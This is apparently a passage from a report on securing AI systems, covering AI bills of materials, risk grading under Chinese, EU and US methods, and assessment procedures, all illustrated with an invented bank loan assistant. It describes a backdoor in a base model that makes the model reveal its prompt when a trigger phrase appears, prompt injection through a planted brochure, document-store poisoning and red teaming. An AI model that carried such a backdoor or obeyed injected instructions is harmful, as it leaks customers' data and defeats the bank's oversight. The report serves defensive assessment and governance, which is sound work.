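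However, the tool may have caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any of the models, which is hard to believe given how many there were, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction method may affect the results.

AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) are particularly weak on security information. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes them as still in their infancy in this area. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) reports that developers of the formats are now working towards records that a computer can verify.

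### Deciding whether to trust a supplier

A list of components doesn't show whether the supplier is careful. The Bank of Russia recommends that financial firms develop their own method for judging this, and gives 14 factors to consider:

- **Outside checks:** a conformity assessment of the infrastructure that hosts the data or model, and an assessment or certificate for the secure development process.
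- **Regular reports from the supplier:** security audits, licence audits, and vulnerability analyses with penetration tests.
- **The supplier's security work:** a threat model that includes insiders, the protections described in the model's documentation, a secure development process, constant monitoring with prompt notice of incidents, and a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.
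- **Components:** a software specification, rules and an inventory for open-source parts, including agents and plugins, and the results of tracing data sources.
- **The firm's own work:** a risk assessment that it has carried out itself.

The recommendations set no weights or pass mark, so two banks could examine the same supplier and reach opposite decisions. A small supplier with a well-made model might lack most of the paperwork, while a large one could have all of it and still have trained its model on poisoned data. Tracing data sources is the only recommendation that deals directly with the training data.

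The inventory of agents and plugins supplies information missing from the Indian list. A bank could sensibly use CERT-In's elements to describe the product and the Russian factors to decide how far to trust that description.

### An AIBOM for the bank's assistant

A short AIBOM for the loan assistant might look like this, with all names and figures invented. The supplier, Larch, built its model by further training a public model called Fenland.

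| Element | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Larch Chat 4.2, text generation | Supplier |
| Developer and origin | Larch Systems; based on Fenland 2 | Supplier |
| Licence | Commercial; Apache 2.0 for Fenland 2 | Supplier |
| Data | Fenland 2: web pages, no list published. Further training: 40,000 customer service dialogues, March 2026 version | Supplier |
| Software | Model server 3.1, tokenizer library 0.9.4 | Supplier |
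| Hardware | Graphics processors in the supplier's data centre | Supplier |
| Performance | 94% correct on 500 loan questions | Supplier |
| Use | General loan questions; not for approving loans | Supplier |
| Access control | Two-step login for staff who can change the weights | Supplier |
| Known vulnerabilities | Tokenizer library 0.9.4: under investigation | Supplier |
| Signatures | One for the weights, one for this list | Supplier |
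| System prompt | Version 12, with hash and date of last change | Bank |
| Document store | 214 documents, each with its source and the employee who approved it | Bank |
| Account tool | Version 2.3; can only read data, and only for the logged-in customer | Bank |

The bank added the last three rows to its internal copy. They go beyond CERT-In's minimum, but without them the record would leave out the parts that the bank itself can change.

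The bank never receives the weights of the model it rents, so it can verify only the signature on the list and has to rely on the supplier to run the model that the list describes.

### What the record would reveal

| Event | Would the AIBOM help? |
|---|---|
| Researchers find a serious flaw in tokenizer library 0.9.4 | Yes, a search for the name and version finds it |
| An intruder replaces the weights on the supplier's server | Yes, if the supplier checks the signature each time it loads them |
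| Someone reports that the March 2026 dialogues contain planted examples | Yes, the data entry names them |
| Someone reports that a website in Fenland 2's training data was malicious | No, because nobody published a list of the pages |
| An outsider gets a false brochure into the document store | Partly, since the record shows its source and who approved it |
| A thief steals the supplier's signing key and signs an altered model | No, the signature is valid |
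| A contributor plants a backdoor in Fenland 2 before its release | No, all the entries are correct |

In the last case, suppose the contributor trained Fenland 2 to reveal everything in its prompt whenever a question contains a certain odd phrase. Fenland's developer doesn't notice and signs the model. Larch confirms that the signature is valid, trains the model further and signs the result. The bank then receives an accurate AIBOM for a model with a backdoor.

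Larch's further training might not remove the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning by later users and additional safety training. The Australian Signals Directorate lists fine-tuning and pruning, which removes parts of a model, among the methods that can reduce some poisoning. Both sources can be right, but a bank shouldn't treat a supplier's fine-tuning as proof that a model is clean.

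Larch's 500 loan questions would reveal the backdoor only if one of them contained the phrase. The Australian Signals Directorate also points out that comparing test results is worthless if someone has tampered with the reference data. SEI found that NIST's draft omitted this attack. The Directorate suggests training several models on different data and investigating any that disagree, but concedes that this may be too expensive for lower-risk uses.

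According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers are also trying to find backdoors by examining a model's internal workings, or to detect triggers while the model is running. Until these methods are reliable, the account tool's access rule limits the damage. The trigger phrase would make the model reveal the system prompt and the retrieved brochures, but not another customer's balance.

The AIBOM becomes useful once somebody discovers the backdoor and announces that Fenland 2 is affected. The bank can search its records, find the model's name in the entry for Larch Chat 4.2, and switch off the assistant the same day. If Larch had provided only CERT-In's minimum elements, the AIBOM might not have mentioned Fenland 2.

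## Risk: how systems are sorted and graded by seriousness

The bank now has a list of its assets, a list of possible attacks and a record of the components behind its assistant. It can't deal with everything at once, so it has to decide what comes first. Regulators must likewise decide which systems need the strictest rules. China, the European Union and the United States each rank seriousness differently, and the bank's assistant gets a different result under each.

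### Classes and grades

Classifying a risk means deciding what kind it is (e.g. "prompt injection"), and grading it means deciding how serious it is (e.g. "major"). CSET describes classifying an AI system as identifying its observable characteristics and giving it a predefined label. Labels of this kind have no order, so a bank that knows it faces prompt injection and data poisoning still doesn't know which to tackle first. Grades do have an order, but an engineer who knows only that a risk is "major" doesn't know what to repair.

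Official titles often confuse classification with grading. The European Commission's "classification" of high-risk AI systems is a grading, since "high" ranks above "limited". The *AI Risk Classification Framework* that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs issued on 7 July 2026 covers both tasks. The authority responsible for a sector first identifies the type of risk from a table and then assesses it.

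A document can also sort risks without grading them. DLA Piper's *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) pointed out that the EU's AI Act divides systems into four risk levels (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal), while the first version of China's framework only sorted risks by kind. China added grades a year later.

### How China's framework sorts risks

TC260, China's standards committee on cybersecurity, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It sorts nearly thirty risks into three groups. The framework is guidance, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) compares it to NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

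| Group | Where the harm starts | Typical risks | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | In the technology itself | Hallucination, bias, poisoned data, leaks of personal data | The model invents an interest rate |
| Application | In the way people use it | Deepfakes, crime, access to knowledge about weapons | A fraudster has the assistant write convincing letters |
| Derivative | In its wide use across society | Lost jobs, energy use, loss of human control | The bank closes its telephone service |

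Accounts differ on when the derivative group was added. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes it as new in 2025, whereas Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes all three groups to the 2024 version. SESEC is right about the headings, since the 2024 text had only two main groups, but that text already included some of the wider social risks under "application".

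Version 2.0 also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious. A system's grade depends on where it is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. Sheehan and Singer found this scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Its drafters wanted each sector's regulators to adapt it. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard.

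TC260 has since replaced the framework with version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026 according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) on 新华网, the website of China's state news agency. The new version keeps the three groups and the three grading factors but adds separate headings for agents and for robots. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng explained that an agent's actions in software can now have physical effects.

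Other countries' lists left open whether tampering with a document store during use is data poisoning. The new version of the Chinese framework, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), counts it as data poisoning, along with tampering with web sources or an agent's memory. The brochure with the false 4 percent rate therefore falls into this class, although nobody trained a model on it.

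A brochure with a hidden instruction can belong to both risk groups. Malicious instructions in a model's input are an inherent risk. If the assistant follows the instruction and uses the account tool beyond its authority, the agent is also misusing its permissions, which is an application risk. An assessor who counted the risks in each group would count this brochure twice.

TC260's category of supply-chain risk is also unusual because it concerns foreign governments using export controls to cut off chips, software or services. The bank could lose its assistant this way even if no one attacked a component.

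### China's draft grading standard

TC260's secretariat published the formal grading standard as a draft for comment. *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026) gives the issue date as 15 July 2026. The fullest English account is by China Briefing, a business publication. Under the draft, developers and operators would grade their own applications in three steps.

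1. **Classify the application from three aspects.** These are the scenario, such as finance or healthcare; the task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously; and the system's capability, including how independently it acts.
2. **Grade the risks.** The grade depends on how likely a risk is and how severe its effects would be. The five levels are low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major.
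3. **Take the strictest result.** If one risk is major and all the others are low, the application is major.

An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative effects, and ethics. Only the cyber systems domain corresponds closely to security in the narrow sense. The others also include accidents and social harms, so a high grade doesn't necessarily mean that an application is easy to attack.

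The bank's assistant belongs to the finance scenario. Its task is mainly to generate content, though customers may rely on its answers when they choose a loan, which is close to decision support. Its capability is modest because it can look up a balance but can't change one.

The draft's three aspects differ slightly from the framework's three factors, with the task in place of the scale of use. Scale can still affect the grade through severity, because a leak that exposes two million customers is worse than one that exposes two hundred.

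China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *China* both give the comment deadline as 13 September 2027, and China Briefing notes that a 14-month consultation is unusual. The year is probably a mistake for 2026, because consultations like this normally last about two months and 13 September 2026 was exactly 60 days after publication. If so, the consultation has already closed.

The final standard will probably be a recommended one, coded GB/T. China Briefing still expects regulators to use it as a benchmark when they enforce binding laws, and state-owned companies may write it into their tenders. In July 2026, TC260 invited participants to draft security documents for AI in finance, healthcare and broadcasting, so banks may get more specific instructions.

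### What a grade would lead to

TC260's draft practice guide on AI application security, from January 2026, uses the same five levels. It would require every organisation that builds or runs an application to have a security maturity level at least as high as the application's grade. A separate standard covers how to measure maturity. If the bank's assistant were graded level 4 and its supplier's maturity level was only 3, the supplier would have to improve or the bank would have to replace it.

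This gives the bank a reason to grade leniently. China Briefing advises companies to design their products around a target level, because lowering the grade of a finished application will cost more. A company can get a lower grade honestly, for example by limiting what an assistant may do, or dishonestly, by understating how likely an attack is.

Outside checks would make that harder. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a mix of company self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

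### Taking the highest level or the average

A small grid shows how much the rule for combining grades matters. The grid, its thresholds and all the ratings below are invented for illustration and don't come from the Chinese draft.

| | Minor (under €100,000) | Serious (€100,000 to €10 million) | Severe (over €10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rare** (less than once in ten years) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Occasional** (between once in ten years and once a year) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
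| **Frequent** (more than once a year) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Level 1 stands for "low" and level 5 for "extraordinarily major". Suppose the bank hasn't yet set the account tool to refuse requests about other customers. An assessor might then rate one risk from each of the five domains like this:

| Domain | Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | A planted brochure makes the assistant reveal thousands of balances | Occasional | Severe | 4 |
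| Information | The assistant quotes a wrong interest rate | Frequent | Minor | 3 |
| Physical world | Hardly any, since the assistant controls no machine | Rare | Minor | 1 |
| Cognition and derivative effects | Customers trust the assistant and stop reading their contracts | Occasional | Minor | 2 |
| Ethics | People who write in a minority language get worse answers | Occasional | Minor | 2 |

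The strictest-level rule puts the assistant at level 4, "major". Averaging the five ratings gives (4 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 2) / 5 = 2.4, which rounds to level 2, "general". The choice of rule could therefore lead to very different requirements for the supplier.

The average has a serious flaw, because harmless entries lower it. If the assessor added five trivial risks at level 1, the average would drop to 17 / 10 = 1.7, although the highest level would still be 4 and the balances would be just as exposed as before.

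The strictest-level rule also gives the bank a reason to fix the worst problem first. If the bank sets the account tool to refuse requests about other customers, the leak becomes rare and drops to level 3. The assistant's overall grade also drops to level 3, while the average falls only from 2.4 to 2.2. To lower the overall grade to level 2, the bank would have to reduce both the leak and the wrong interest rates.

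But a single mistaken rating can decide the whole grade. Suppose an assessor rates twenty risks, none of them major, and has a 5 percent chance of wrongly rating each one major. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A longer, more careful list would make a false "major" even more likely. The rule also gives an application with one major risk the same grade as an application with ten.

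The highest level is still the better choice for a security grade, since an attacker needs only one way in. The bank should publish the individual ratings along with the overall level, so that others can see which risk determined it.

### Grading by legally listed use

Under the EU's AI Act, the grade depends mainly on what a system is for. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a regulated product, or such a product itself, if the product already needs an outside check before sale. Some medical devices are examples. Otherwise, its intended purpose has to appear on a list in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas:

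- biometrics;
- critical infrastructure;
- education;
- employment;
- essential private and public services;
- law enforcement;
- migration and border control;
- justice and democratic processes.

The entry that matters most to a bank, listed under essential services, covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. The bank's assistant explains loans but doesn't evaluate anyone, so it isn't high-risk. The bank mainly has to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system.

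If the bank then changes the standing instructions so that the assistant also estimates whether a customer could repay a loan, the assistant becomes high-risk because the Act lists that purpose, even though the model, the account tool and the document store remain the same. The Act has exceptions for systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but these don't cover systems that profile people. The assistant doesn't qualify because estimating someone's ability to repay from personal data is profiling.

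With this method, the provider does not have to estimate likelihood. The Act also defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but lawmakers weighed the two in advance for each type of use. Providers can therefore often predict a system's grade before building it. The grade also brings legal duties, including a conformity assessment.

The drawback is that whether a system's use is listed reveals little about its security. If the bank gave its assistant a payment tool, a hidden instruction could make it move money, yet the assistant would still not be classed as high-risk. A small lender's credit-scoring program would be classed as high-risk even if it were well protected and used only ten times a year.

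Providers have to judge borderline cases themselves. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on deciding which systems are high-risk, and took comments until 23 June. The guidelines deal only with this question and leave the resulting duties to later guidance, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* lists the intended purpose, the provider's documentation and self-assessment among the guidelines' topics. The rules for listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028.

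Listing a use also doesn't settle which computer programs count as high-risk. Annex III includes the pricing of life and health insurance, which insurers have long done with fairly simple statistical models. EIOPA's *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026), which the EU's insurance supervisor sent to the Commission in July, concerns two types of these models, generalised linear models (GLMs) and generalised additive models (GAMs). If the Commission excluded them, two insurers could charge the same customers the same prices, but only the one using a more complicated model would have a high-risk system.

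### Grading by impact

US federal agencies grade their information systems by a method that predates today's AI. NIST published it in 2004 as Federal Information Processing Standard 199 (FIPS 199), which is mandatory for most federal systems. An agency assesses how much harm would follow if a system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. It rates the potential impact as low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic.

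The agency first rates each type of information in the system on each of the three properties. For each property, the system then gets the highest rating of any information in it. A companion standard, FIPS 200, takes the highest of these three ratings as the system's overall level, which agencies call the "high-water mark". The higher the level, the more protections the agency has to start from.

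The standard doesn't bind a private bank, but the bank could borrow the method:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' account data | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Loan documents | Not applicable, because they are public | Moderate | Low |
| Standing instructions | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Conversation logs | Moderate | Low | Low |
| **Assistant as a whole** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** | **Low** |

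These ratings are one assessor's judgement. Availability is rated low because customers can still telephone the bank. The overall level is moderate, and averaging the ratings would give the same result, since (2 + 2 + 1) / 3 is about 1.7, which rounds to 2.

The two rules differ more for a government website that publishes tsunami warnings. It holds no secrets, so confidentiality is low, but a false or missing warning could kill people, so integrity and availability are high. The average is (1 + 3 + 3) / 3, or about 2.3, which rounds to moderate, while the high-water mark is high. Averaging lets the low confidentiality rating partly offset the other two, even though having no secrets doesn't make a false or missing warning less dangerous.

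This grade does not depend on likelihood. The bank would get "moderate" with or without the access rule on its account tool, because the rule makes a leak less likely but no less harmful. An agency therefore can't lower its grade by making optimistic guesses about attackers. Likelihood is considered in a later step, which NIST covers in a separate guide to risk assessments, Special Publication 800-30.

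The method also fails to account for misuse, such as when a customer gets the assistant to recommend shares. An assessor could stretch "integrity" to cover the bad advice, but FIPS 199 defines integrity in terms of altered or destroyed information. The Chinese domains of information and cognition cover such advice more naturally.

### The assistant under all three methods

The table compares the assistant with two altered versions. In all three, the account tool rejects requests about customers other than the one logged in. The Chinese levels come from the invented grid.

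| Version | China's draft, with the invented grid | EU AI Act | US impact level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions and looks up balances | 3, relatively serious | Not high-risk | Moderate |
| Can also make payments | 4, major | Not high-risk | Moderate, or high if losses could be major |
| Can also estimate who could repay a loan | 4, major | High-risk | Moderate |

The payment tool raises the Chinese level because a hidden instruction could now make it take money from the logged-in customer's account, and the access rule doesn't prevent that. The repayment estimates also raise the level because, if they were unfair to some groups, the harm would be frequent and serious.

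A company can't convert a grade from one of these methods into a grade from another. In the US method, "moderate" is the middle of three levels and refers only to impact, while SESEC uses "moderate" for the second of the Chinese framework's five levels. In the EU, "high-risk" is a legal status. Customers learn very little from a supplier's claim that its product is "moderate-risk" unless the supplier also names the method.

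### Likelihood when the attacker adapts

Many security specialists doubt that anyone can estimate the likelihood of an attack. Past attacks are a less reliable guide to the future than past floods, because attackers study defences and adapt to them. If the bank left the brochure upload page unprotected because it judged attacks through that page to be rare, an attacker would have a good reason to choose it.

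Attackers' abilities also change quickly. Version 3.0 of China's framework warns that people can now launch complex cyberattacks by describing what they want in ordinary language. There is also little evidence about defences. In 央广网's report, Wang Zhiwei of the Chinese internet regulator's technical centre said there is still a lack of regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails.

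Grades can hide large differences between estimates. Suppose a successful attack would cost the bank €4 million, and experts' estimates of its yearly probability range from 1 to 50 percent. The expected yearly loss is then between €40,000 and €2 million. On the invented grid, those extremes fall in levels 2 and 3, so the disagreement looks minor.

Assessors can instead evaluate the attacker rather than the attack. NIST's guide to risk assessments has them consider an attacker's capability, intent and choice of targets. For the brochure, the bank could ask who can add documents, what they would gain and how much skill they would need. It would also have to consider how often they could try, since an attack that usually fails may succeed after enough attempts.

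The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends numerical estimates wherever modelling is possible. Where the margins of error are too large, it recommends working systematically through scenarios and stating the level of risk clearly. In that case, the bank could describe step by step how a brochure gets into the store and what happens next, without giving a percentage it can't support.

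Grading by impact alone avoids the problem, but it gives a high grade to almost any system with access to valuable data. The grade also can't show which of two equally harmful attacks to deal with first. It makes sense to use impact to set the minimum level of protection and rough estimates of likelihood to decide the order of the work.

### Grids that rank risks wrongly

Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, made the best-known case against likelihood-and-severity grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed that a grid can give the higher grade to the smaller risk. This is easy to reproduce with the invented grid:

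| Problem | How often | Cost each time | Expected cost a year | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leak | Once in nine years | €110,000 | About €12,200 | 3 |
| A recurring fault | Nine times in ten years | €90,000 | €81,000 | 2 |

The fault gets a lower level than the leak, although it costs more than six times as much per year. Both are classed as "occasional", even though the fault happens eight times as often, and each leak costs just over €100,000 while each fault costs just under that threshold.

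Better thresholds would rank this pair correctly but create other errors. Risks with the same expected cost lie along a curve, because doubling the frequency of an incident cancels out halving its cost. This curve cuts through the grid's rectangular cells, so a single cell can contain risks of very different sizes. "Severe" in the invented grid has no upper limit, so a loss of €11 million and a loss of €5 billion get the same rating.

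Cox found that the errors are worst when frequent harms tend to be small and rare harms large. In such cases a grid can be "worse than useless", meaning it ranks risks less reliably than chance. Security risks often follow this pattern. Failed password guesses happen every hour, while the theft of a whole customer file might never happen.

Defenders of grids reply that expected cost isn't the only thing that matters. A bank might survive losing €81,000 a year for decades but go bankrupt after one very large leak, so it may have good reasons to rank the rare disaster higher. Harms such as unfair treatment are also hard to express in euros. People with different training can discuss a grid together, which is harder with a statistical model.

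These replies justify using a grid for a first sorting, but not as the only basis for a decision. Cox himself recommended using grids with caution and explaining the judgements built into them. For the bank, this means recording the estimates behind each rating and rechecking any rating near a threshold. This matters especially under China's strictest-level rule, because one risk just over a threshold could raise the grade of the whole application.

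### When a grade goes out of date

A grade describes a system at one moment, but AI systems change often. Different events make each kind of grade out of date:

| Change | China's draft | EU AI Act | US impact level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier installs a new model | May change, since capability and likelihood may differ | Same | Usually the same |
| The bank adds customers' letters to the document store | May change | Same | Confidentiality of the store rises |
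| Someone publishes an easy new jailbreak | May rise | Same | Same |
| The bank starts using the answers to approve loans | Probably rises | Becomes high-risk | May rise |

The Chinese grade reflects the most changes, so it also needs the most updating. The EU grade stays valid longest, but only because it omits most of what would matter to an attacker. The EU list of high-risk uses can also become outdated, and the Commission has the power to add new uses.

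Under TC260's draft practice guide, operators would repeat their security tests every year and whenever monitoring detects a small change in risk. After a major incident, or a significant change in the scenario or in the system's intelligence or scale, they would first test whether the security design still works. If it doesn't, they would have to return to the planning stage, where the system is graded.

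The guide doesn't specify how large a change must be to count as "significant". The operator can keep the old grade if the design passes its tests, even though a failure may now do more damage. For example, if the number of customers who use the assistant rises from 5,000 to 500,000, the account tool could still pass every test, but a leak might expose a hundred times as many people. It would be safer to review the grade after every significant change, whatever the tests show.

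A supplier can change a rented model without the bank noticing, so the bank's contract should require notice of every new version. The bank could also record the model version and the list of tools next to the grade. If these no longer matched the AIBOM, an employee would know to review the grade.

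## How an assessment is carried out

The grade of the bank's loan assistant determines how much protection it needs. To find out whether the assistant has that protection, an assessor must turn general requirements into specific checks, run them and judge the results. Some national procedures focus on testing the finished system, while others cover how developers built it or which protections surround it.

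### The Chinese procedure

China has a national standard for assessing machine-learning algorithms, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 42888-2023* (2023), which took effect on 1 March 2024. Providers can use it to assess their own algorithms, and regulators can refer to it when they carry out assessments. It has no normative references, meaning an assessor does not have to follow any other document to use it.

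The procedure has five stages. For the loan assistant, they could look like this:

1. **Preparation.** The assessor agrees with the bank on what to examine, collects the inventory and the AIBOM, and sets up a copy of the assistant with made-up customers.
2. **Plan.** The assessor picks the requirements that apply, chooses a method for each and writes down what will count as a failure.
3. **Execution.** Testers run the tests, read documents, talk to staff and keep records.
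4. **Conclusion.** The assessor compares the results with each requirement and decides whether the assistant meets it.
5. **Report.** The assessor writes everything up in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests.

The assessment plan has to define what counts as a failure before the results are known. For example, testers might obtain another customer's balance in one of 200 conversations. If the plan counts any such leak as a failure, the assistant fails. Without that rule, a manager close to a launch date might dismiss the leak as a fluke. GB/T 45654-2025, the Chinese standard for generative AI, sets numerical pass marks for some checks, but in many cases the assessor has to choose the limit.

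### Requirements for the technology and for the service

GB/T 42888-2023 sets separate requirements for an algorithm's technology and for the service that uses it, each with its own assessment methods. A technology provider develops the algorithm, and a service provider applies it. The bank's supplier is therefore a technology provider, and the bank is a service provider. If the bank trained an adapter for the model, it would arguably be both.

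The technology clause is relevant throughout an algorithm's life, from design to retirement, while the services clause is relevant mostly during deployment and operation. The technology clause fills about seven pages and the general clause on services two, but another 15 pages or so, about half the standard, are annexes on "algorithm recommendation services". These annexes are normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to apply them where they are relevant.

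The bank needs the annexes even though its assistant doesn't recommend anything. The State Administration for Market Regulation counts five kinds of algorithm as recommendation technology: those that generate content, push personalised content, rank and select, search and filter, or schedule and make decisions. The assistant fits the first kind because it writes answers, and the fourth because it searches a document store.

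Shangguan, Hu and colleagues (2021) completed a draft for comment of the standard, *Information security technology*, on 27 July 2021, and the final text followed two years later. CSET translated the draft and described it as security guidelines for model developers, with procedures for assessing how susceptible algorithms are to cyberattacks. The final text is broader than that description because it also covers services.

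The title changed from "Security specification and assessment methods" to "Assessment specification", and the number of drafting organisations grew from 18 to 34. The new organisations included Beijing Xiaoju, which runs the ride-hailing app Didi. Didi depends on scheduling algorithms of the kind the annexes cover.

Assessing the technology separately from the service makes it clear who has to fix what, but both assessments can miss an attack that depends on the two together. The supplier might find that its model sometimes obeys hidden instructions and consider this tolerable, because the model on its own can't reach any customer data. The bank might check that the account tool gives customers their correct balances. Both could pass their own assessments without anyone testing the complete assistant with a brochure that contains hidden instructions.

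### What programs can check and what needs people

The Russian Federation's new testing method has 117 requirements and covers predictive, generative and conversational models. It draws on FSTEC's Order 117 (the shared number appears to be a coincidence) and on a method document that FSTEC approved on 12 April 2026. The requirements are spread over nine stages of a system's life, but six of those stages contain 99 percent of them, which leaves about one requirement for the other three combined.

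Basharin, who presented the method, suggested starting with about 25 key requirements. The choice depends on what regulators demand, whether the damage would be irreversible and how common the attack is. To judge how common attacks are, Basharin used public incidents from 2024 and 2025 and the list of top ten risks for language models from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. A company that stopped after these requirements would be best prepared for attacks that were already well known in 2025.

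Basharin estimated that programs can take over 70 to 80 percent of the checking. The rest needs experts or management decisions.

| Check | Done by | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality and history | Program | Tools look for errors and record changes to datasets |
| Outside components | Program | Scanners examine libraries and model files whenever developers integrate new code |
| Known attacks | Program | Tools such as Garak and PyRIT attack the model before release |
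| Inputs and outputs | Program | Filters work while the system is running |
| Drift | Program | Monitoring shows whether data or results are changing |
| Threat modelling | People | Experts go through the design and work out possible attacks |
| Data sources | People | Someone checks the licence and legal status, then approves the source |
| Labels | People | Two people label the data, and an expert decides whether they agree well enough |
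| High-risk actions | People | A person stays involved when the system does something with serious consequences |
| Chained attacks | People | Testers combine several steps, such as prompt injection, use of a tool and removal of data |

The division is sensible, but an automated check can create false confidence. ModelScan, one of the suggested scanners for model files, missed every attack of one type in tests by Qin and colleagues. A company could scan every model it downloads, file the clean results as evidence and still load malware.

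Testing for chained attacks requires people. A program can send thousands of known jailbreaks to the bank's model overnight, but someone who knows the bank has to think of a route like the one in the brochure attack. For that attack to work, the document has to get into the store, the search program has to find it, the model has to follow its instructions and the account tool has to respond. The method doesn't yet include tests for retrieval, so the bank's testers would also have to design this test themselves.

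Every organisation currently starts from the same list of 117 requirements. In the longer term, Basharin plans to add three profiles: a minimum profile, one for companies and one for critical infrastructure.

### Checking how developers build a model

Tests of a finished model can easily miss a backdoor, so an assessor can also look at how the developer works. Russia's draft standard on secure development takes this approach. It extends GOST R 56939-2024, a general standard for developing secure software, with two processes specific to AI.

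**Dataset management** is meant to keep training data accurate and to stop attackers from compromising a model through its data. Developers must protect the systems that store and process the data, analyse datasets with suitable tools, follow written rules, and have more than one person label the same examples (cross-annotation).

A simple agreement rate can make labels look better than they are. Suppose two employees label 100 photos for the bank's card checker. Each marks 10 as forged, and they agree on 90 photos. This means they both marked only 5 of the same photos as forged and disagreed on 10 others. Among the photos that at least one of them marked as forged, which matter most, they disagreed twice as often as they agreed. A developer who reported only the 90 percent would hide this, whether the cause was poor training or an employee who had deliberately mislabelled cards.

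**Secure training** is meant to stop the training environment from introducing errors or vulnerabilities. Developers have to protect that environment, use trusted machine-learning frameworks, and apply protections that suit the training process. They also need procedures and measures for training quality. For instance, an assessor could ask who was able to change the training program and compare the answer with the access log.

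The draft also changes some of the general processes. Developers have to write security requirements for the model as a separate object, include AI attacks in their threat model, and simulate an attacker during testing. Makers of ordinary software that uses AI for only some functions must consider the AI requirements in their design, threat modelling and tests. If an outside firm built the bank's website, these rules could affect that firm too.

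Padaryan and colleagues argue that requirements should match what existing tools can check. They have an interest in this because their institute also builds such tools. By May 2026 its testing platform could test models for vulnerability to evasion, privacy attacks and poisoning, and it supported images, tables, time series and video. Support for text classification was planned but not yet available. The draft covers generative AI, so its requirements at that point went beyond what this platform could check, although the institute had separate tools for language models.

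One of those tools, SLAVA, is a benchmark of about 14,000 tasks on history, social studies, political science and geography, based on sources close to the Russian state's position. It has little to do with attacks, but as in China, "secure" AI can come to include giving politically acceptable answers. An assessor should report these results separately, because a good score doesn't show whether a stranger can steal a balance.

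The main limit of process checks is that they cover only the developer's own work. If the bank's supplier followed both new processes perfectly, its own training would be well controlled, but the public model it started from might already have contained a backdoor.

### Red teams in South Korea

A red team acts as an attacker and looks for ways into the system, often without a fixed list of tests. South Korea's science ministry and KISA published a guide to AI red teaming in July 2026. According to MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on AI-related cyber threats, red-teaming practices* (2026), the ministry said it did so because conventional security frameworks are increasingly inadequate for assessing AI threats and red teaming has become more important for finding vulnerabilities.

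Digital Policy Alert's *Korea Ministry of Science and ICT and Korea Internet and Security Agency* (2026) reported that the guide defines targets in four layers. The choice of target determines what counts as a successful attack. A red team that attacks only the bank's model succeeds each time the model obeys a hidden instruction, whereas a team that attacks the whole service succeeds only when it obtains an account balance. Two teams could therefore run the same attack on the same assistant, and one would report a serious weakness while the other reported that the protections had worked.

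A red team is more likely than a checklist to find something nobody expected, but its results are harder to compare because they depend on the team's skill, ideas and time. The Russian method reduces this problem by combining a fixed list of requirements with attack scenarios that people design.

### From an attack to a control in the United States

American federal agencies start from controls, which are individual protections or procedures. NIST lists them in Special Publication 800-53 and gives each a code. For instance, AC-6 is "least privilege", the rule that people and programs should have only the access they need. The catalogue is much older than today's chatbots, so an assessor has to work out which controls protect against which AI attacks.

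*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) offers one such mapping. It was written by MITRE staff and is not government policy. It identifies 100 controls that AI may affect and divides a system into four elements: the environment (such as servers and networks), the platform (the software), the models and the data. A table lists the relevant controls for each threat and describes the remaining risk.

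For indirect prompt injection, they list six controls, all under the platform. The right-hand column applies them to the bank.

| Control | What it could mean for the assistant |
|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | The assistant can read only the logged-in customer's accounts |
| AU-6, review of audit records | Someone regularly examines the account tool's log |
| CM-5, access restrictions for change | Only two employees can add documents |
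| SI-3, malicious code protection | A scanner checks uploaded files |
| SI-4, system monitoring | Unusual calls to the account tool set off an alarm |
| SI-10, input validation | A filter looks for instructions hidden in documents |

The data column is empty for this threat because Kressel and colleagues define AI data as data for training and tuning. That definition excludes the bank's document store, as do many definitions of poisoning.

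A brochure that contains a false interest rate but no hidden instruction fits best under "content manipulation", where someone alters numbers or formatting in a document to deceive the AI. That threat has four controls, and only one of them, SI-10, is also listed for indirect prompt injection. An assessor who confused the two threats would therefore plan mostly the wrong tests.

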